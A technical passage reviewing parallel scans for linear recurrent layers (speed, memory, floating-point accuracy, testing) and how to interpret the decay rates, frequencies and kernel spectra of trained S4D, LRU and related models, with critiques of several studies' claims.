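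Researchers have since applied the combining rule to nonlinear problems by repeating the scan. *PaPi* (Bizzi, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) solves differential equations that have a diagonal or block-diagonal linear part and a nonlinear correction. The method starts with a guess for the whole trajectory and evaluates the correction at all time steps at once. These values become the b terms of a linear recurrence, a scan computes a better trajectory, and the process repeats. Eight repetitions were enough for all but the most difficult of the paper's problems, which took 32. The method relies on the nonlinear correction being small, because the bound on the method's error grows with the size of the correction.

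## What decides the speed and accuracy of a scan

Over 16,384 steps, a scan is usually far less than 1,000 times as fast as a well-written loop, even though it needs less than a thousandth as many rounds. This is because it does more arithmetic, moves more data and has a limited number of processors. A scan also adds numbers in a different order, so its results rarely match the loop's to the last digit.

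### Extra work on a limited number of processors

Martin and Cundy estimated the cost for N modes, L steps and p processors. A loop takes 2NL operations, one multiplication and one addition per mode and step. Their scan takes a time of

6N(L/p + log₂p).

The factor of 6 is there because the method goes over the sequence twice, and each combination takes two multiplications and one addition. The term L/p is the length of the stretch that each processor handles alone, and log₂p comes from the short scan that joins the stretches. Dividing the sequential time by the parallel time gives the speed-up formula from the previous section, pL/(3(L + p·log₂p)).

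The GPUs of 2017 had up to 3,200 groups of arithmetic units, and each group could act as one processor. The next table compares Martin and Cundy's measurements for one sequence and 32 modes with the formula's values, where p is the smaller of 3,200 and L.

| Steps | Speed-up from the formula | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 9.5 | 0.22 |
| 4,096 | 106 | 2.9 |
| 65,536 | 680 | 41.8 |

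The formula counts only arithmetic. The scan was slower than the loop on short sequences because of repeated passes over the data and communication between processors, which the formula leaves out.

The scan's speedup over the loop also shrinks when the loop can process more modes or sequences in parallel. At 65,536 steps, the speedup fell from 41.8 times with 32 modes to 17.5 times with 128. In whole networks with two layers of 256 units, the scan made training 1.4 to 9.2 times as fast on single sequences of 65,536 steps. On batches of 16 sequences of 4,096 steps, which contain the same total number of steps, training was 0.98 to 1.38 times as fast.

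The time taken by the rest of the network also limits how much a faster scan can help. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) applied scans to reinforcement learning, where a linear recurrence is also used to estimate how much each action contributed to later rewards. In one test with a large network, computing this estimate with a plain loop took about 2.2% of each training update, so even an instantaneous scan could have made training only about 2% faster.

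Orvieto and colleagues found that diagonal linear layers trained about 8 times as fast as a dense ReLU network on sCIFAR, the pixel-sequence task. Their detailed timings instead compare the LRU with a tanh network, which made 2.0 training steps per second on sCIFAR on an A100 GPU, against 15.9 for the LRU. Across the six Long Range Arena tasks, the LRU was from 1.9 times (ListOps) to 29 times (text) as fast as the tanh network. These figures combine the savings from a diagonal matrix with those from the scan, so they don't show how much the scan contributes. Even with the scan, the LRU was slower than S4D on Pathfinder (15.5 steps per second against 24.5), though it was faster on document retrieval (5.7 against 3.0).

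*Parallel Scan Recurrent Neural Quantum States for Scalable Variational Monte Carlo* (Merali, Hibat-Allah and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by running the same LRU with and without a parallel scan. The test used an H100 GPU and a physics problem in which the sequence is a chain of L spins. The scan was faster. The paper reports that the time per training step grew roughly as L·log L, but its table of training runs shows steeper growth, from 71 ms at 64 spins to 900 ms at 256. That is a factor of 12.7, whereas L·log L growth would give 5.3 and L² growth would give 16. A likely reason is that each layer ran 64 modes on 1,024 samples, or 65,536 separate recurrences. Once the GPU has no idle processors, the total number of operations matters more than the number of rounds.

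A scan also has to store the states of the whole sequence. With 256 complex modes in single precision, the states for one Path-X sequence take 34 MB per layer, so a batch of 32 sequences takes 6.4 GB across six layers. A loop that only generates output can discard each state after using it.

### Chunks and fused operations

Combining two pairs of single-precision real numbers takes three arithmetic operations but requires reading 16 bytes and writing 8. If all of these bytes move to and from the GPU's main memory, an H100 uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. A scan is fast only if the intermediate results stay in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units.

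Programmers reduce data movement by fusing operations, which means writing one GPU program that reads the inputs, performs all the rounds and writes only the final states. (Such a program is called a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a layer.) In one of Zehnder's algorithms, fusing the preparation of the pairs with the scan reduced the number of arrays read or written from 11 to 6. For 4,096 sequences of 128 steps, the fused scans were 1.6 to 5.7 times as fast as a compiled scan that wrote its results to main memory after every round. Secrieru, Brixi and colleagues (2025) note in *Sliding Window Recurrences for Sequence Models* that the best scan routines process long sequences about as fast as the GPU can copy them. Those routines can be made faster only by moving less data.

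A long sequence does not fit into fast memory, so the program cuts it into chunks. It scans each chunk as if the state before it were zero, then adds the state carried over from the previous chunk, multiplied by the right power of λ. The last resulting state carries over to the next chunk. If the last chunk is only partly full, the program has to fill the rest with the pair (1, 0), which leaves the state unchanged. Filling it with (0, 0) would erase the final state, which a model needs to continue the sequence.

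Secrieru and colleagues change the layer itself to suit the hardware. They use chunks of 16 steps and carry information from each chunk only to the next one, so an input can affect the layer's output for at most 31 steps. Language models with 1 billion parameters that combined these layers with attention layers, which handle longer distances, ran 10–40% faster than optimised Transformers and predicted text equally accurately. The method would not work for a layer that relies on slow modes, because a mode with λ = 0.99 still retains 73% of an input after 31 steps.

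Published speed-ups depend heavily on the loop used for comparison. *ScanWeaver* (Wu and Zolnikov, 2026) describes a compiler that automatically turns a recurrence into a GPU scan. For 1,024 steps, the compiled scan took 0.032 ms, a loop written as a single GPU program took 0.469 ms, and an ordinary PyTorch loop took 51.7 ms. The scan was about 15 times as fast as the single-program loop and 1,600 times as fast as the PyTorch loop. The 110-fold difference between the two loops does not come from parallelising over time. Even in the scan, most of the time went into starting the program, synchronising and moving data rather than arithmetic.

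Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026), in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, timed five implementations of the BD-LRU, a layer whose transition matrix consists of small dense blocks. With blocks of size 4 and a batch of four sequences, one training step on an H100 took the following times in milliseconds (a dash means that the run exceeded their time limit):

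| Implementation | 256 steps | 1,024 steps | 4,096 steps | 16,384 steps | 65,536 steps | Memory at 4,096 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch loop | 78.4 | 300 | 2,383 | – | – | 1,597 MB |
| PyTorch scan | 16.9 | 20.8 | 49.7 | 195 | 776 | 2,219 MB |
| PyTorch scan, compiled | 3.2 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 37.4 | – | 406 MB |
| Triton scan | 3.2 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 26.7 | 106 | 2,109 MB |
| Triton scan, compiled | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 64.8 | 546 MB |

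The compiled scan in Triton, a language for writing fused GPU programs, takes almost the same time for 256 and 1,024 steps because fixed overheads dominate. From 4,096 steps on, the GPU is fully occupied, so quadrupling the length nearly quadruples the time. Compiling the PyTorch scan made it five times as fast at 4,096 steps without changing the algorithm. Dubinin and colleagues describe the parallel scans as more than 100 times faster than the loop. The best scan is 530 times as fast at 4,096 steps but only about 25 times as fast at 256, and their baseline is the slow kind of PyTorch loop.

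Fusing too much can make a scan slower. One of Zehnder's fused programs kept more intermediate values than fit in the registers, the fastest memory, and at 4,096 steps it was slower than the unfused scan. For sequences of 16 steps or fewer, a simple loop with one thread per sequence was faster than the scan in every test. These tests all had at least 4,096 sequences to process in parallel.

### Block-diagonal layers

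Dense blocks let some coordinates of the state influence each other with fewer multiplications than a fully dense matrix requires. Multiplying two transition matrices with N blocks of size m takes N·m³ multiplications. For a state of 768 numbers, that is 768 with m = 1, 12,288 with m = 4 and 196,608 with m = 16, compared with 453 million for a fully dense matrix.

The measured time rises much more slowly. When Dubinin and colleagues held the parameter count at about 1 million, a training step on 4,096-step sequences took 4.0 ms with m = 1, 4.5 ms with m = 4 and 6.4 ms with m = 8. Larger blocks use more parameters each, so there are fewer of them, and moving data takes much of the time anyway.

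If the blocks were the same at every step, diagonalising them would normally give an equivalent layer of separate modes, so the extra multiplications that blocks require would be wasted. In the BD-LRU, the blocks depend on the input, so no fixed set of modes describes the layer.

The mixing paid off most on a task where order matters. The input is a sequence of 16 permutations, and after each one the network has to output the combined effect of all permutations so far. For permutations of five elements, the best accuracies were:

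| Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BD-LRU, m = 1 (diagonal) | 21.5% |
| BD-LRU, m = 2 | 33.8% |
| BD-LRU, m = 3 | 48.4% |
| BD-LRU, m = 4 | 88.2% |
| BD-LRU, m = 5 | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% |

These are the best of five runs. Training was unreliable, and the average with m = 4 was only 53.1%. A related layer, the H-LRU, mixes each coordinate with its own past values instead of with other coordinates. It reached only 37.7% with m = 5, even though its transition matrices can have negative and complex eigenvalues. Dubinin and colleagues conclude that such eigenvalues are not enough and that how the state mixes matters more.

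On simpler tasks, most of the gain came with m = 2. Accuracy at recalling associations from earlier in the sequence rose from 77.9% to 100%, and accuracy at copying selected tokens rose from 83.5% to 96.4%. On a compression task, the paper attributes the large gain between m = 1 and m = 2 to negative eigenvalues. Its diagonal layer has only positive real decay factors, so these experiments do not measure how much of the benefit a diagonal layer with complex eigenvalues could provide.

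In language models with about 210 million parameters, larger blocks reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only slightly. Perplexity was 20.7 for the diagonal layer, 19.8 with block size m = 2 and 20.5 with m = 8. Mamba-2 and DeltaNet had lower perplexities of 18.7 and 16.6.

### Rounding errors in loops and scans

The combining rule is associative for exact numbers but not for floating-point ones. In single precision, (1 + 100,000,000) - 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 - 100,000,000) gives 1. A scan and a loop group the terms differently, so they round differently.

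A parallel scan is often more accurate than a sequential loop. For plain sums, where λ = 1, *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) proves that the error bound for adding n numbers is proportional to log₂n in a binary tree and to n when they are added one by one. For 16,384 numbers in single precision, the relative bounds are about 8·10⁻⁷ for the tree and 10⁻³ for the loop. *Reduced Floating-Point Precision Implicit Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the loop's typical error grows only as √n, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

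A decaying mode shrinks old rounding errors along with old inputs. In a loop, the worst-case error therefore grows to about 1/(1 - |λ|) rounding errors instead of n. This limit is 10 when |λ| is 0.9 and about 16,700 when |λ| is 0.99994, so modes that decay slowly need more precision.

Low-precision formats also lose small inputs when the state is large. With λ = 0.999 and a constant input of 1, the state should approach 1,000. A loop that uses the exact λ but rounds the state to bfloat16 after every step gets stuck at 256, because the next representable number is 258 and each step adds less than half of that gap. Recursive doubling with the same rounding after every pass gives 996 after 16,384 time steps, because it adds numbers of similar size. A large difference between a scan and a low-precision loop therefore doesn't prove that the scan is wrong.

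Storing λ itself in bfloat16 is worse. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.99609, which has a time constant of 255 steps. A λ of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1, so its mode never decays. A λ of 0.99 rounds to 0.98828, which shortens the time constant from 99.5 to 85 steps. Zehnder's library accepts only single precision. The Triton code of Dubinin and colleagues accepts lower-precision inputs but converts them to single precision for the scan.

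Rounding λ = 0.99994 to the nearest single-precision number can change λ^16,384 by 0.05%, and repeated squaring keeps this error. It is better to compute λ^k directly from the layer's parameters as exp(-kν + ikθ), without first rounding λ.

### Underflow and growing states

Powers of a small λ soon become too small to represent. In single precision, 0.5^k becomes 0 at k = 150 at the latest, and 0.9^k after nearly 1,000 steps. This is harmless in an ordinary scan, because it only means that a state from that long ago no longer has any effect.

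Underflow causes trouble in a tempting shortcut that replaces the scan with a running sum:

x_k = λ^k·(b_0 + b_1/λ + b_2/λ² + … + b_k/λ^k).

The formula is correct in exact arithmetic. With λ = 0.5, however, 1/λ^k exceeds the largest single-precision number at k = 128 and becomes infinite. Once λ^k rounds to 0, the program multiplies zero by infinity and returns "not a number". Zehnder rejected a version based on running sums of log λ for the same reason. In that application, λ is 0 at each boundary between episodes, and two or three of these resets were enough to produce invalid results.

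The safe approach is to compute only factors λ^(k-j) with j no larger than k, which never exceed 1 for a stable mode. *ELSA* (2026), which applies a scan to attention, similarly keeps every exponent at or below zero.

Growing modes cause a different kind of discrepancy. Wu and Zolnikov found that all their implementations agreed closely with a sequential reference when they kept the parameters within bounds. When they used an exponential parameterisation that let the states grow rapidly, tiny rounding differences became large absolute differences. They attribute these large differences to the parameterisation, not to errors in the scan. In a mode with λ = 1.01, for example, an initial difference of 10⁻⁶ grows to 0.027 after 1,024 steps. The LRU's formula prevents such growth.

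The distinction is sound, but growth can also hide a programming error. Dividing the difference by the size of the state helps to tell such an error from rounding. Repeating the run in double precision also helps, because it shrinks rounding differences by a factor of several hundred million but leaves a programming error the same size.

### Tests for an implementation

The most informative test compares the scan with a plain loop, both in double precision. It uses random inputs, complex eigenvalues and a nonzero starting state, with lengths such as 1, 1,000 and 1,025 as well as powers of two, so that some chunks are only partly full. The largest difference, divided by the largest state, should be around 10⁻¹² or less for modes that are not extremely slow. Rerunning only the scan in the precision it will use in practice then shows how much accuracy it loses. In JAX, double precision has to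 be switched on explicitly, or the reference loop will silently run in single precision.

The next test uses an input that is all zeros except for a single 1. With an input weight of 1, the state k steps later should be λ^k, which can be computed separately in double precision as exp(-kν + ikθ). For λ = 0.9·exp(iπ/6), the state after 12 steps is 0.282. Placing the 1 just before and just after a chunk boundary checks the state carried between chunks. If the state is nonzero before the 1, the scan is using future inputs. The test also catches operands in the wrong order.

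A long constant input of 1 shows whether small errors accumulate. The state should approach 1/(1 - λ), which is 100 for λ = 0.99 and 0.878 + 1.792i for the oscillating mode above. Slow modes take many steps to approach this limit. With λ = 0.99994, the limit is about 16,667, and the state has reached only 63% of it after 16,384 steps. For a finite run of n inputs, the exact value is (1 - λ^n)/(1 - λ). This test would have exposed the bfloat16 loop that got stuck at 256. It cannot detect swapped operands, because all steps are identical and so their order doesn't affect the result.

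Zehnder warns that mistakes in GPU scan programs often produce finite, plausible numbers, which a check for infinite or invalid values would miss. He therefore compares every GPU program with an independent sequential version before timing it. The gradients need the same comparison because the backward pass is a separate scan with its own order of operands and, for complex modes, may require a conjugate.

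Several untimed runs should come first so that the measurement excludes compilation, and the clock should stop only after the GPU has finished. Zehnder uses 20 untimed runs, followed by five trials of 50 timed runs each, and reports the smallest of the five medians. The baseline should be a loop that runs as a single GPU program, at the batch size and sequence length the layer will use.

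## Reading decay rates and frequencies in trained layers

Computing decay rates and frequencies from a trained layer's parameters takes a few lines of arithmetic, but using them to understand the network is harder. A mode's frequency is independent of how long it retains an input, although several studies treat a low frequency as a sign of long memory.

### From saved parameters to steps

A mode's decay rate and frequency can be read from its discrete eigenvalue λ, the number that multiplies the mode at each step. For the LRU, λ is exp(-exp(ν_log) + iθ). An S4D file contains the logarithm of α, the frequency ω and the logarithm of Δ. If α = 0.5, ω = 31.4 and Δ = 0.01, the zero-order hold gives λ = exp(-0.005 + 0.314i), so the time constant is 200 steps and the period is 20 steps. The bilinear rule gives almost the same values here, 205 and 20.2 steps, but the two rules diverge widely at high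 frequencies, where the zero-order hold may also alias.

This mode makes ten turns per time constant. A mode that makes only a tenth of a turn in that time never visibly oscillates, so its period is not worth reporting.

An eigenvalue has to be read together with its residue. In *Decision S4*, Bar-David, Zimerman and colleagues (2023) trained diagonal state-space layers to control simulated robots. They plotted the powers of individual eigenvalues, some of which decayed much faster than others, and interpreted these plots as showing the range of each state coordinate. They cautioned that the output depends on the state only through the output weights, and also plotted the complete kernels. One kernel was largest at short lags but still had non-negligible values at the longest lags.

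The residue must include every factor that scales the input. In S4D with the zero-order hold, this factor is (e^(Δa) - 1)/a, which has a magnitude of about 0.01 in the example. With stored weights b = 1 and c = 0.8, the residue is then about 0.008 rather than 0.8. In the LRU, the factor is the trained input scaling, which starts at about 0.045 for a mode with |λ| = 0.999. Leaving out that initial factor would make the mode look 22 times too strong.

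A step can be a pixel, a token, a byte, or an audio sample, depending on the model. At 16,000 audio samples per second, a time constant of 2,000 steps is an eighth of a second. In deeper layers, each step still corresponds to one input position, but the values there already mix information from other positions. So a period of 12 tokens in layer 5 is a rhythm in the output of layer 4 that may not appear in the text.

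### The frequency response of one mode

The frequency response shows how strongly a mode reacts to an input that oscillates at a given frequency. Feed in exp(iφk), which turns by φ at each step. An input from j steps ago contributes r·λ^j·e^(-iφj) relative to the current one, and adding up all the past inputs gives

H(φ) = r/(1 - λe^(-iφ)).

If φ equals θ, the contributions all point in the same direction and add up to a peak of height |r|/(1 - |λ|). If φ differs from θ, each older contribution is turned slightly further, and the contributions largely cancel once they turn far enough within the mode's memory. A mode with a long memory includes more old contributions, so even a small mismatch makes them cancel.

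The decay therefore sets the width of the peak. The response falls to 1/√2 of its maximum, or half the power, at a distance of

2·arcsin((1 - |λ|)/(2√|λ|))

from θ. For slow modes this is close to 1 - |λ| radians, or one divided by the time constant. Solozabal and colleagues use the same response formula to describe each mode as a filter that resonates at its own frequency.

The next table compares three modes. Frequencies are in cycles per step, so 0.5 is the highest possible.

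| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.99·exp(1.131i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time constant (steps) | 1.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Period (steps) | none | none | 5.6 |
| Residue | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Peak frequency | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Peak height | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from peak to half power | 0.115 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Amplitude in the kernel after 10 steps | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Amplitude in the kernel after 100 steps | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.007 | 0.007 |

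All three peaks are equally high, although the first residue is 50 times as large as the others. A slow mode accumulates so many inputs that a small residue is enough to produce a peak of the same height.

If a layer keeps only the real part of its output, the third mode's peak splits into two, at 0.18 and -0.18, each about half as high. For a real input, the two peaks carry the same information, so a plot needs to show only the positive frequencies.

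### Low frequency and long memory

The first two modes in the table are low-pass, meaning they respond most strongly to inputs that hardly change. After ten steps, the first has lost 99.9% of an input, while the second retains 90%. The third mode responds to a rapid oscillation and retains an input for exactly as long as the second.

In *Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also distinguish decay, which determines how much of a stored contribution remains, from rotation, which determines how much of it the output weights pick up at a given moment.

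Flipping the sign of every second entry turns any low-pass kernel into a high-pass one without changing its memory, because the absolute value of each entry stays the same. For a single mode, this replaces λ with -λ and shifts the frequency response by half a cycle per step, moving the response at frequency 0 to 0.5. The mode λ = -0.99 is therefore high-pass, with its peak response at 0.5, the highest possible frequency, and has a time constant of 99.5 steps.

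A pure delay is another counterexample. A kernel that is 1 at lag 200 and 0 everywhere else copies the input from 200 steps ago, but its response is equally strong at every frequency, just like that of a kernel that only passes on the current input. The two responses differ in phase, which a power spectrum discards.

The width of a peak is a better indicator of memory length than its position. A kernel that lasts only a few steps responds similarly to neighbouring frequencies, so a sharp peak at any frequency implies a long memory. But a kernel can have a long memory without a sharp peak, as the delay does.

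Associating low frequencies with long range makes some sense because, in many kinds of data, whatever persists over a long stretch also changes slowly, and a low-pass filter keeps it while removing rapid variation. But this describes the signal, whereas how far back a layer's memory reaches can be measured from its kernel, for example by finding the lag by which the kernel has accumulated 99% of its total squared size. For the three modes in the table, taken as complex numbers, reaching 99% takes 4, 230 and 230 entries.

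### Eigenvalue magnitudes across models and tasks

The broadest survey of trained eigenvalues is *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, by Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025). They compared S4, the LRU, Mamba-2 and three forms of attention on five tasks. Three came from the Long Range Arena: ListOps, film reviews read byte by byte, and images as pixel sequences. The other two were recalling the values of keys that appeared earlier among 64 key-value pairs, and predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. For each task, they kept the overall architecture similar, trained with four random seeds and compared the eigenvalues before and after training.

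Attention can be included by rewriting it as a recurrence. Attention divides its weighted sum of past inputs by a normalising number, and the ratio of two successive normalising numbers acts as an eigenvalue that multiplies the whole state. Unlike the eigenvalues of a stable recurrent layer, this ratio can exceed 1, and it then amplifies older inputs again.

On the Long Range Arena tasks, the models that performed well had many eigenvalues with magnitudes near 1, at least in the first layer, and few near 0. On recall and word prediction, where a model can discard most of the input, eigenvalues near 0 were more common in the successful models. S4 and the LRU rarely had eigenvalues near 0, and both scored below 1.5% on the recall task, compared with more than 99% for Mamba-2 and softmax attention. This fits the limitation of fixed transitions described earlier.

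The magnitudes also changed during training. In S4, most started between 0.5 and 1 and ended sharply concentrated around 1, in all tasks and layers. In the LRU, they started close to 1 and often moved away from it, most clearly on ListOps and images. These are changes in decay, so they do not contradict the earlier evidence that frequencies tend to stay near their starting values.

The main figures show only magnitudes, so frequencies can't be read from them. An appendix plots the eigenvalues of S4 and the LRU in the complex plane. There the LRU's eigenvalues shift in a similar way in every layer, while S4's remain spread around a circle. Rickenbach and colleagues say that these plots need further investigation. The appendix's overview and the plot's caption also give different colours for the trained eigenvalues. The circle is odd because the HiPPO matrix from which S4 starts has only real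 eigenvalues. This suggests that the plot shows either the diagonal part of S4's matrix without the low-rank correction, or a diagonal version of the layer.

"Near 1" is also too coarse a description of memory. In one summary, Rickenbach and colleagues count all magnitudes between 0.7 and 1 as a sign of retention, but a mode at 0.7 has a time constant of only 2.8 steps. Even closer to 1, small differences matter. On an image of 1,024 pixels, a mode at 0.99 has lost almost all of the first pixel by the last one, while a mode at 0.999 still has 36% of it. A histogram of time constants on a logarithmic scale would separate these cases.

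Their theoretical argument is a proposition that expresses the output as a sum over past inputs, each multiplied by the product of the eigenvalues at the steps in between. They call these products the gains from input to output. The proposition assumes orthonormal eigenvectors, meaning perpendicular ones of length 1, but a transition matrix can be fixed over time without having them. The proof needs only a basis that is the same at every step, so the formula holds more widely than stated. The products are harder to interpret as gains when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. If the eigenvectors are nearly parallel, two large modes can almost cancel, as in the earlier 2×2 example. Even with perpendicular eigenvectors, how much of a mode reaches the output depends on the input and output weights.

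When a model's transition depends on the input, the product of the eigenvalues across steps matters more than their distribution. If a layer's eigenvalue is 1 at 99 steps and 0 at one step, 99% of its eigenvalues are 1, but that one step erases everything before it. A mode in such a model also has no single time constant. In the layer of Wang and colleagues, the current input speeds up or slows down the decay of all modes together by a factor of up to 16. A mode with a baseline time constant of 100 steps can therefore have a time constant anywhere from about 6 to 1,600 steps, depending on the current input, although the ratio between two modes' time constants never changes.

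The link between the spectra and performance is a correlation across six models that differ in many other ways. The LRU in this study scored 68.9% on images and 40.1% on ListOps, compared with 89.0% and 60.2% in the original paper, so its eigenvalues on these tasks are those of a poorly trained network. Rickenbach and colleagues did not tune each model fully, and they advise caution about ListOps because all models did badly on it. They also examined Transformers that other researchers had first trained to reconstruct corrupted inputs. These performed far better on images and reviews than the Transformers in the main study, but their eigenvalue distributions looked much the same. This weakens the link, since a spectrum can evidently show that a model forgets information but not whether it forgets the right information.

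### Kernel spectra in models of source code

Two studies from the Technical University of Darmstadt examined S4D kernels in networks that process source code. In *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect security vulnerabilities in functions from the Linux Debian kernel and the Chromium browser. They cut each function off at 256 tokens. All six networks had the same input and output stages and differed only in the block between them:

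- an ordinary convolution
- a depthwise separable convolution, which filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels
- an S4D layer
- an S4D layer between the two stages of a depthwise separable convolution
- a convolution followed by an S4D layer
- State Memory Replay (SMR), which multiplies the output of a convolution by the original token embeddings, followed by an S4D layer

For each trained S4D kernel, the power spectrum was computed, along with its dominant frequency (the one with the most power) and its entropy, which measures how widely the power is spread across frequencies. The two convolutional networks have no S4D kernels to analyse.

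| Network | Dominant frequency (cycles per token) | Corresponding period (tokens) | Entropy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | – | – | – | 87.66 |
| Depthwise separable convolution | – | – | – | 87.57 |
| S4D | 0.18 | 5–6 | 3.94 | 87.02 |
| Depthwise separable convolution with S4D | 0.086 | 12 | 3.97 | 87.17 |
| Convolution, then S4D | 0.14 | 7 | 4.21 | 86.22 |
| SMR, then S4D | 0.02 | 50 | 3.79 | 88.03 |

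Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that S4D alone learns only short-range dependencies, whereas S4D after SMR performs best because it learns long-range ones. The spectra show that the preceding block changes the kind of filter S4D learns, but they don't establish how long the filter's memory is. The third mode in the earlier table has a frequency of 0.18 and a time constant of 99.5 steps, so a period of five or six tokens can go with a memory of hundreds of tokens. In the time domain, the study measured the kernels' largest values and sharpest jumps, but not how long the kernels lasted.

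The entropies do not support the argument either. If they use natural logarithms, 3.79 corresponds to power spread evenly over about 44 frequencies and 3.94 to about 51, so the supposedly long-range kernel is hardly more concentrated than the short-range one. A clear peak at 0.02 with much less power at frequency 0 would be better evidence, because a kernel must last for much of a 50-token period to separate those two frequencies.

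The differences in performance are small as well. The best network and S4D alone differ by 1.2 points in accuracy, or about 27 of the roughly 2,270 test functions, and the paper reports no repeated runs. About 90% of the functions are not vulnerable, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right more often than the best network, whose accuracy was 88.26%. This is not surprising, since training gave extra weight to the rare class. In the published results, recall equals accuracy for every network, which indicates that the scores are averages over both classes weighted by size. Averaged this way, the F1 score of the program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be about 85.5.

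F1 also does not rise steadily as the dominant frequency falls, since the network with a frequency of 0.14 scored lower than the one with 0.18. The plain convolution, with a filter size of 6, beat three of the four networks that contained S4D. If a filter this short does that well, the task is a poor test of long-range memory. Each network also had only one S4D or convolution layer, so the results may not apply to deep networks.

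Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied a deeper model, the 12-layer CodeSSM, in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*. Each layer has one S4D kernel that runs forwards through the code and one that runs backwards, and all channels share them. The model did better than a comparable Transformer at finding answers to programming questions, but worse at type inference (working out the data types in a program).

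They point out that the dominant frequency can mislead, because a kernel may have a sharp peak at one frequency and most of its energy elsewhere. They therefore combine two other measures, the spectral centroid and the ratio of the response in the lowest 10% of frequencies to that in the highest 40%. The spectral centroid is the average frequency, with each frequency weighted by the strength of the response there. A kernel counts as low-pass if its centroid is below about 0.16, high-pass if it is above about 0.33, and band-pass if it is in between. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the kernels of these same models and acknowledge that other models may need different ones.

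The centroid describes the spectrum better than a single peak does, but it is also a poor measure of memory. A mode with λ = 0.8 has a centroid of about 0.15 and counts as low-pass, although its time constant is only 4.5 steps. A mode with λ = -0.8 has the same time constant but counts as high-pass. The two delay kernels described above have lags of 0 and 200, yet both have a centroid of 0.25.

After fine-tuning on type inference, the forward kernels of layers 1 and 4 moved to higher frequencies and became high-pass and band-pass. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards short-range dependencies that discards the long-range context the task requires. They also tested how well the network's hidden states separate pairs of tokens by their distance in the program's syntax tree. Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy at long distances, as their interpretation predicts. But they report that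 the network lost syntactic information particularly at short distances, which is surprising if it shifted towards short-range dependencies. They say this is because two kernels per layer lack the capacity to learn short-range patterns well.

They also argue that two high-pass kernels in the same layer reinforce each other because the layer multiplies their outputs. However, multiplication can have the opposite effect, since the product of two signals that flip sign at every step never changes sign and may vary slowly. A kernel's frequency describes the layer's behaviour only up to a nonlinear step such as this multiplication.

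The study then tried three redesigns. The first, CodeSSM-HF, adds a convolution over three neighbouring tokens in parallel with the S4D kernels and has 11 layers instead of 12. The other two use 8 or 1,024 kernels in each direction instead of one. Two of the tasks use the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct result in a list, here multiplied by 100. The scores are averages over three runs:

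| Model | Code search (MRR) | Question answering (MRR) | Type inference (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSSM | 25.31 | 76.02 | 59.24 |
| CodeSSM-HF | 30.26 | 78.33 | 60.04 |
| 8 kernels | 31.30 | 79.80 | 61.22 |
| 1,024 kernels | 28.19 | 76.01 | 60.38 |

Code search improved by up to 6 points, which is large compared with the standard deviation between runs of at most about 0.5. The analysis therefore led to better models, but it is less clear that the improvement confirms the diagnosis. The largest gain came from using eight kernels, which adds capacity at all frequencies. On type inference, the task that prompted the analysis, the additional convolution gained only 0.8 points, and a version that grouped its channels differently scored 58.76, below the original model. CodeSSM-HF also has more high-pass kernels in its early layers than CodeSSM, although Wu and colleagues had blamed such kernels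 for the original problem. They explain that these kernels now occur together with low-pass or band-pass ones, so the layer covers both ranges.

A network this deep can carry information further than any one of its kernels. Twelve layers that each pass information 100 tokens along can together carry it 1,200 tokens. Wu and colleagues found that CodeSSM's hidden states still captured relations between variables in programs of up to 8,000 tokens, although the model was trained on inputs of 256 tokens. The kernels' filter types do not explain this ability, and Wu and colleagues say its exact mechanism is unclear.

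### Local filters on images

Solozabal and colleagues trained S4D networks on CIFAR-10 pixel sequences. The trained kernels had peaks one image row apart and were nearly zero after the first few rows. When the sequence is arranged as an image, those peaks lie directly above the current pixel. A kernel that extends over a hundred steps in the sequence is thus a small local filter in the image, similar to the filters in the first layer of a convolutional network.

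They then retrained the network with shorter and shorter kernels. Accuracy did not fall even when each kernel had only 32 entries. Such a kernel covers lags 0 to 31, so a single layer can no longer access the pixel directly above, which is 32 steps back. It can still access that pixel's right-hand neighbour, and several stacked layers can reach further. The original network may well have used the peaks at 32 and 64, but a network can be equally accurate without them.

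Two further experiments suggest the same thing. Replacing all but the first S4D layer with layers that pass their input on unchanged reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. Shuffling the pixels of all images in one fixed order, which removes the local structure, reduced the accuracy of S4D-Lin from 90.4% to 64.5%.

The pattern of peaks depends on the data. On Path-X, the kernels peaked every 128 steps, again the length of one image row. ListOps has no rows, and neither its sequences nor the kernels S4D learned from them had comparable peaks.

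These tasks belong to *Long Range Arena* (2020), a benchmark whose requirements include long inputs so that it can assess how well models capture long-range dependencies. Solozabal and colleagues conclude, however, that models can solve even its hardest tasks with a memory much shorter than the input. The shortened kernels demonstrate this for CIFAR-10, but the evidence for Path-X is weaker because it comes from the shape of the kernels.

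*On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2023) reports a compatible result for attention. It identifies two properties that help on the benchmark, smoothness and locality, and shows that building both into attention improves a Transformer's results without adding trainable parameters. Smoothness corresponds roughly to a preference for low frequencies, and locality to a preference for short range. The two are compatible because a low-frequency kernel can have short range, as 0.8^k does.

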